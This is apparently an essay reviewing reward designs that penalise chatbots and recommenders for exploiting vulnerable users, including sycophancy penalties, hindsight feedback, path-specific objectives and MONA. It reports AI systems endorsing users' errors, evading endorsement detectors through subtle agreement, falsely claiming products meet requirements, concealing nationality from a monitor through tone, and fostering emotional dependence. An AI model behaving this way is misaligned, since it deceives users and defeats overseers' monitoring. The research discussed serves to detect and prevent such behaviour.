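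*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) compared how models pitched explanations to Indian and American students with different profiles, and found significant differences in 209 of 928 comparisons. A simpler explanation helps a student who is lost but holds back one who could follow a harder one. An audit therefore has to score both how useful the replies are to each group and how often they do harm, so that refusals and oversimplified answers aren't mistaken for protection.

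### The privacy cost of detecting vulnerability

The most informative tests need sensitive information about users. Kempermann and colleagues gave their judge 14 facts about each user. Including up to five of those facts in the user's question made the models' answers safer for highly vulnerable users, but the judge still rated the answers about a point lower when it saw the full profile. A company that collected such profiles to protect people would also have the information that an advertiser or a trained chatbot needs to target them.

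A chatbot that holds personal information about users can also affect what they reveal next. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. Those whose chatbot used a survey about them or remembered earlier conversations sought advice and shared information differently from the others. The team also asked whether people regretted what they had disclosed. Companies with memory features could ask their own users the same question.

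Researchers can avoid some of these drawbacks. Matched requests can use invented customers instead of real people's data. For live conversations, Xu and colleagues propose judging the situation from what the user says and does, without diagnosing them, and letting the assessment expire when the situation changes. This would leave no permanent record that someone is vulnerable, but it would make it harder to notice a dependence that builds up over months. Studying such dependence requires linked records, which researchers can collect from volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study at the end and let them ask to have their data deleted.

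## Reward designs that penalize exploitation

A developer who can measure exploitation can subtract it from the reward, so that training stops favouring it. The developer can also change who supplies the reward and when they supply it, stop rewarding the system for changing people, or limit what it knows about its users. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from proofs and simulated users.

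### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a model agree with mistaken users more often than it already did. Their solution is to subtract a fixed amount, λ*, from the reward of every response that endorses the user's error:

λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Here β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses that endorse the error, and m₀ is the average over its other responses. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero, because training wouldn't increase endorsement even without it.

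In the running example, the base policy endorses bad plans 20% of the time, the pressure is 5, and susceptible users give every endorsement 0.4 more reward than candour. Then m₁/m₀ is exp(5 × 0.4), so the penalty λ* is 0.4, which exactly cancels the reward gap. Endorsement of bad plans stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%. A developer who thinks 20% is too high can use a larger penalty, and 0.8 would reduce endorsement to about 3%.

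Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that endorse errors no more often than the base policy, the one this penalty produces is closest to what training would have produced without it. The penalty changes the balance between endorsing and correcting errors but not the relative odds of any two corrections. If training was also teaching the model to write clearer corrections, the model keeps that improvement.

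The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, since it would otherwise penalize a chatbot for confirming a correct answer. Someone therefore has to determine whether the user is wrong, which is much easier for an arithmetic problem than for a personal dispute.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty that keeps average endorsement at its starting level. This penalty can do almost nothing to prevent the policy from targeting susceptible users. If a quarter of users are susceptible and the policy can identify them, training in the running example raises endorsement to 65% for them and lowers it to 5% for everyone else. The average is still about 20%, so the calculated penalty is close to zero. To protect susceptible users, the developer has to set a separate penalty for them.

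Pinterest had a similar problem with a penalty in its live ranking. Wang and colleagues first penalized pictures that people opened and left within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but a longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the trends turned positive for both groups. They could see the problem because they measured the groups separately, although they measured engagement rather than welfare.

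Shapira and colleagues gave a proof for their correction but did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Full training has given less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing endorsement only when the person was at fault. Their first version failed. A revised version eliminated endorsement in one training run, reduced it in another and did not reduce it in a third. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, so these failures don't refute it, but they are a reason to repeat any test over several training runs.

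### Endorsements the detector misses

The penalty also depends on a detector that recognizes endorsement. A chatbot can endorse a plan without saying so, for example by discussing only its advantages. Suppose the detector in the running example misses these subtle endorsements, which make up a fifth of all endorsements before training. At that point, it catches endorsements in 16% of all answers and misses them in 4%.

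A penalty of 0.4 cancels the extra reward for obvious endorsements. Subtle endorsements keep their extra reward, so training multiplies the odds of a subtle endorsement over a candid answer by about 7.4. Endorsements rise to about 36% of answers, and about 65% of those are subtle. Detector results would still suggest an improvement, because the endorsements it can recognize fall from 16% to 13% of answers.

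A larger penalty helps only up to a point. Even a penalty large enough to eliminate every obvious endorsement would leave total endorsement at 27%, all of it subtle. More optimization increases endorsement, which reaches about 75% with a penalty of 0.4 and an optimization pressure of 10. The detector misses more than nine tenths of those endorsements.

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes stay the same during training, but a model may find new ways to get past it, as the booking chatbot did when it learned to talk users out of their trips. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against a detector risks exploiting its systematic errors. Developers should therefore check the finished model with human reviewers or with another detector not used in training.

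Penalizing candid answers by mistake makes a chatbot colder. Suppose the detector catches every endorsement but also mistakes a tenth of the candid answers for endorsements because they are warm. These warm answers are the most likely to help someone accept bad news, but a penalty of 0.4 cuts them from 8% of all answers to about 1%, while endorsement stays near 20%.

### Other judges and written principles

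Developers can instead base the reward on the judgment of someone who doesn't share the user's vulnerability, such as a paid rater. But raters can miss errors, as they did in the experiments on misleading answers, and a rater who reads one conversation can't tell whether a widow's nightly chats are helping her.

Another option is to have a language model judge responses against written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods, because explicit rules don't have to reproduce raters' taste for agreement. But the result depends on the rules, and a scoring guide for social harmony can reward a chatbot for leaving errors uncorrected. Williams and colleagues tested a filter based on a written constitution, and it did not clearly outperform the other filters they tested.

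A judge may also lack the necessary facts. Even a careful rater following a well-written rule cannot tell from the conversation alone that a recommended television lacks the feature the customer asked for.

### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for feedback only after the evaluator has seen the outcome. Users who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. False optimism no longer raises the rating if users already know the outcome when they give it.

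Waiting for real consequences is slow and may expose people to harm, so the team simulates the consequences. The chatbot gives its advice, a simulated user makes a decision, and a separate language model predicts the outcome. The evaluator sees this prediction before rating the advice. The prediction may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the prediction.

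The main experiment used a shopping chatbot. Customers wanted a product with a particular feature, but only the chatbot could see the full product details. Language models played the customers and supplied the feedback. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the actual value of the purchases fell. In one case, the chatbot claimed two products had the 8K resolution the customer required, though neither did. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said none of the options had 8K resolution.

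The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the team used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
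| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally (first row), so a company that collects only immediate ratings could miss the problem. Of the designs discussed here, hindsight feedback comes closest to rewarding considered judgement, because the evaluator knows the consequences.

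However, the shopping task is unusually easy to judge because the customer has a clear requirement that the product either meets or doesn't. A simulator for a companion app would have to predict how a year of conversations affects someone's friendships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex processes that unfold over time. If the simulator wrongly predicts that reassured patients will be fine, training will still favour false reassurance, even though the chatbot did not cause the error.

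Hindsight feedback also fails when the system has changed the user judgement that feedback relies on, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still rated their conversations highly.

### Long horizons that count only return visits

Companies sometimes describe rewards for long-term engagement as rewards for long-term value. A longer horizon protects users only if the reward at the end of it measures their welfare. Pinterest's system shows how a company can use the same idea to increase retention. Wang and colleagues define the ideal objective as the expected value of

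R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where each R is 1 if the user returns, or stays active, within a set time after a recommendation, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later returns count.

Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for earlier signals that predict them. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people made that change. Saving pictures and following long chains of related pictures, which the team calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors. People whose sessions exceeded 20 minutes also typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. The team notes that this relationship is observational, so it doesn't show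 that longer sessions cause people to return.

Rewarding the notification-ranking system for this kind of deeper engagement raised the number of weekly users by about 0.11%. The team measured success by sessions, time spent, actions and active users, none of which shows whether people were better off, though some of the additional users may well have been glad of the reminder. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and considered preferences, the longest visits can be worth nothing to the user.

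In a hypothetical case, a companion AI can send a widow either of two replies that would get the same rating that night. If the reply discourages her from ringing her sister, she visits the AI 25 times over the next month. If it encourages the call, she visits 12 times. A monthly reward based on visits would favour the first reply, while one based on whether she is glad of the conversations might well favour the second.

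### Removing the reward for changing people

A reward could also exclude whatever the system gains by changing its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from "delicate" states, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example, since few people would want an engineer to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage.

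Their method traces how an action leads to reward and removes the paths that run through the delicate state. To score a recommendation, the designer estimates how the user's tastes would have developed under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations. The designer then calculates the reward as if those tastes had developed that way whatever the system recommended. The system still earns reward for suiting the user's tastes, but not for making them easier to satisfy.

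Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed changes in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if people's tastes are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. The method also requires estimates of what would have happened otherwise, which experiments alone generally can't supply beyond a single step.

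In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) keep the reward for engagement but add two scores. One measures how well the chosen items would suit the user's initial tastes, and the other measures how well they would suit the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the team treats as a rough stand-in for natural change. A recommender loses reward if it moves users far from both sets of tastes.

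The table shows the average totals for 1,000 simulated histories. The first two recommenders maximized engagement alone, either immediately or over a long horizon.

| How well the items suited | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with both extra scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
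| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained on all three scores unsurprisingly had a higher sum. More usefully, the method still worked when the team trained recommenders on a model of users learned from their past choices. The sum was then 15.52 with the extra scores and 3.36 without them. The learned model overestimated the sum without them as 7.17, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the harm. Carroll and colleagues also had to assume they knew how users choose between items given their tastes, and they deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation increased the recommender's reward.

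Both methods are better suited to preventing new weaknesses than to protecting people from existing ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate theirs with an agent that can reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person into a river. The agent doesn't push the person, but it takes the shortcut if the person has already fallen in, which is sensible when the path is empty. An advertising system designed this way would have no incentive to make anyone a compulsive gambler, but it could still profit from a man who already is one. A penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences could even discourage a system from helping him stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't simply try to keep preferences static.

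A developer could adapt the idea by calculating the reward as if the weakness were absent. In the earlier example, the reward model scores an expensive loan above debt advice only when the user mentions overdue rent. If it scored both replies without that remark, debt advice would score higher. But a good reply should take the overdue rent into account, and without that information the reward model might score a savings account above both. The developer would have to separate the user's need from her weakness, and the two often appear in the same sentence.

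### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method that addresses multi-step plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a chatbot could learn to make users dependent on it now because their dependence brings reward next month. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it seems for the future, made without seeing the actual outcome.

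In one experiment, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used only the summaries to decide whether to approve them. The researchers constructed the data so that using nationality earned more reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it made reasonable decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

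A monitor in this experiment penalized open mentions of nationality, but that penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. The team once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and the model still hid the information in its tone.

MONA doesn't remove the reward for a single bad reply, so Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, where one flattering answer earns the reward at once. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They advise developers to improve their monitoring first.

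They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In another version of the loan experiment, they judged each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The trained model again learned to reveal nationality, because the resulting decisions scored better. When reward depends on outcomes, a system can earn it by influencing those outcomes in ways the overseer doesn't notice.

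For most of the exploitation discussed so far, hindsight seems the better choice. False reassurance and bad financial advice can earn reward in a single reply, and MONA leaves that reward in place. The objection is more serious for a companion that talks to someone for months, because the companion could influence both the person's life and how they later judge it. In that case, approval from an independent overseer would be safer than the user's eventual satisfaction, provided the overseer can recognize replies that encourage dependence.

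### What the policy sees and whose reactions train it

Developers could remove notes and profiles from a policy's input, since it can't target weaknesses it can't detect. But experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that hiding the signs of weakness can replace targeting with a threshold shift. Some targeting may also remain, because users reveal a good deal as they talk.

Developers who hide this information therefore also have to examine whose reactions train the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of validation-seekers among users explained their result, while how much the model had changed overall did not. They recommend auditing and reporting the mix of users as a training setting.

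An audit should count how many ratings susceptible users supply, as well as how many such users there are. Suppose a quarter of users are susceptible and the policy can't distinguish them from the others, who prefer candour. If everyone leaves the same number of ratings, endorsement in the running example falls from 20% to 12%. If susceptible users rate three times as often as the others, they supply half the ratings, and endorsement rises to 24%. The developer can prevent this by giving each user's ratings the same total weight.

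Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding users who reward being challenged. They didn't test this, and it would work only if the chatbot sometimes challenges people during training.

Hiding signs of vulnerability has another drawback, because a chatbot needs them to recognize that someone is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice subtle or gradually emerging signs of risk so that it can respond safely. A developer could let the model see these signs but, in such conversations, have an independent judge supply the reward instead of basing it on the user's reactions. The model could then use the signs to help, and a user's gratitude for bad advice would not add to its reward. This approach depends on the quality of the judge and on recognizing the right conversations, and it needs testing.

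### What companies say they do

OpenAI has published the most specific commitments on emotional reliance among the companies discussed here. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working on emotional reliance and sycophancy. In October, it added emotional reliance to its models' standard safety tests, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. By then, it had also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

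OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new test in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The test could catch a reply that pleads with a user to stay. It doesn't measure whether people become dependent, which could happen through hundreds of replies that each follow the rules.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that the October update reduced replies that broke its rules by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject, and emotional dependence was one of the subjects. The company's harder tests use conversations on which its existing models performed badly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* cautions that error rates on them aren't representative. The tests are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often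 an ordinary user gets a harmful reply.

These documents describe safeguards and tests but don't establish how much weight users' reactions have in the reward. In its April 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply its principles. A company can test for emotional reliance and still train on ratings that favour it, but it then has to use the tests to detect behaviour that its training continues to reinforce.

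Other companies have published methods that offer partial protection, such as Meta's separate safety reward and Anthropic's test of a reward model for disempowering replies. Neither directly bases the reward on what users would say after learning the consequences.

### The cost in engagement

Companies may object that these rewards would drive users away. The simulations by Carroll and colleagues partly support this objection. The extra scores reduced engagement by about 30% compared with long-term optimization, but by only about 8% compared with the recommender that maximized immediate engagement without planning ahead. Much of the 30% drop was therefore engagement that the long-term system had gained by changing its users.

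The shopping experiment suggests that penalizing exploitation can also leave user ratings almost unchanged. People initially rated the honest chatbot almost as highly as the misleading one, and those who used it regretted far fewer of their purchases. A shop has a commercial reason to prevent regret, because returned products and angry customers are expensive. That incentive is weaker for harms that customers never trace back to the company, or notice only after they have paid.

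The reward lost to the penalty also depends on how much of the total comes from susceptible users. In the running example, the penalty of 0.4 lowers endorsement among them from 65% to 20%, which reduces their average reward by about 0.18 points. If they make up 2% of users and everyone chats equally often, the average across all conversations falls by less than 0.004 points, which a company would hardly notice in its engagement figures.

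A company would notice the lost revenue if the few users protected by a penalty supplied much of its income, as heavy losers may do for a casino. No reward design can stop a casino from exploiting compulsive gamblers while preserving the income it earns from their compulsion. Competitors that keep the old reward may also attract the customers the company gives up. A company in this position is therefore unlikely to adopt an effective penalty unless regulators require all its competitors to do the same.
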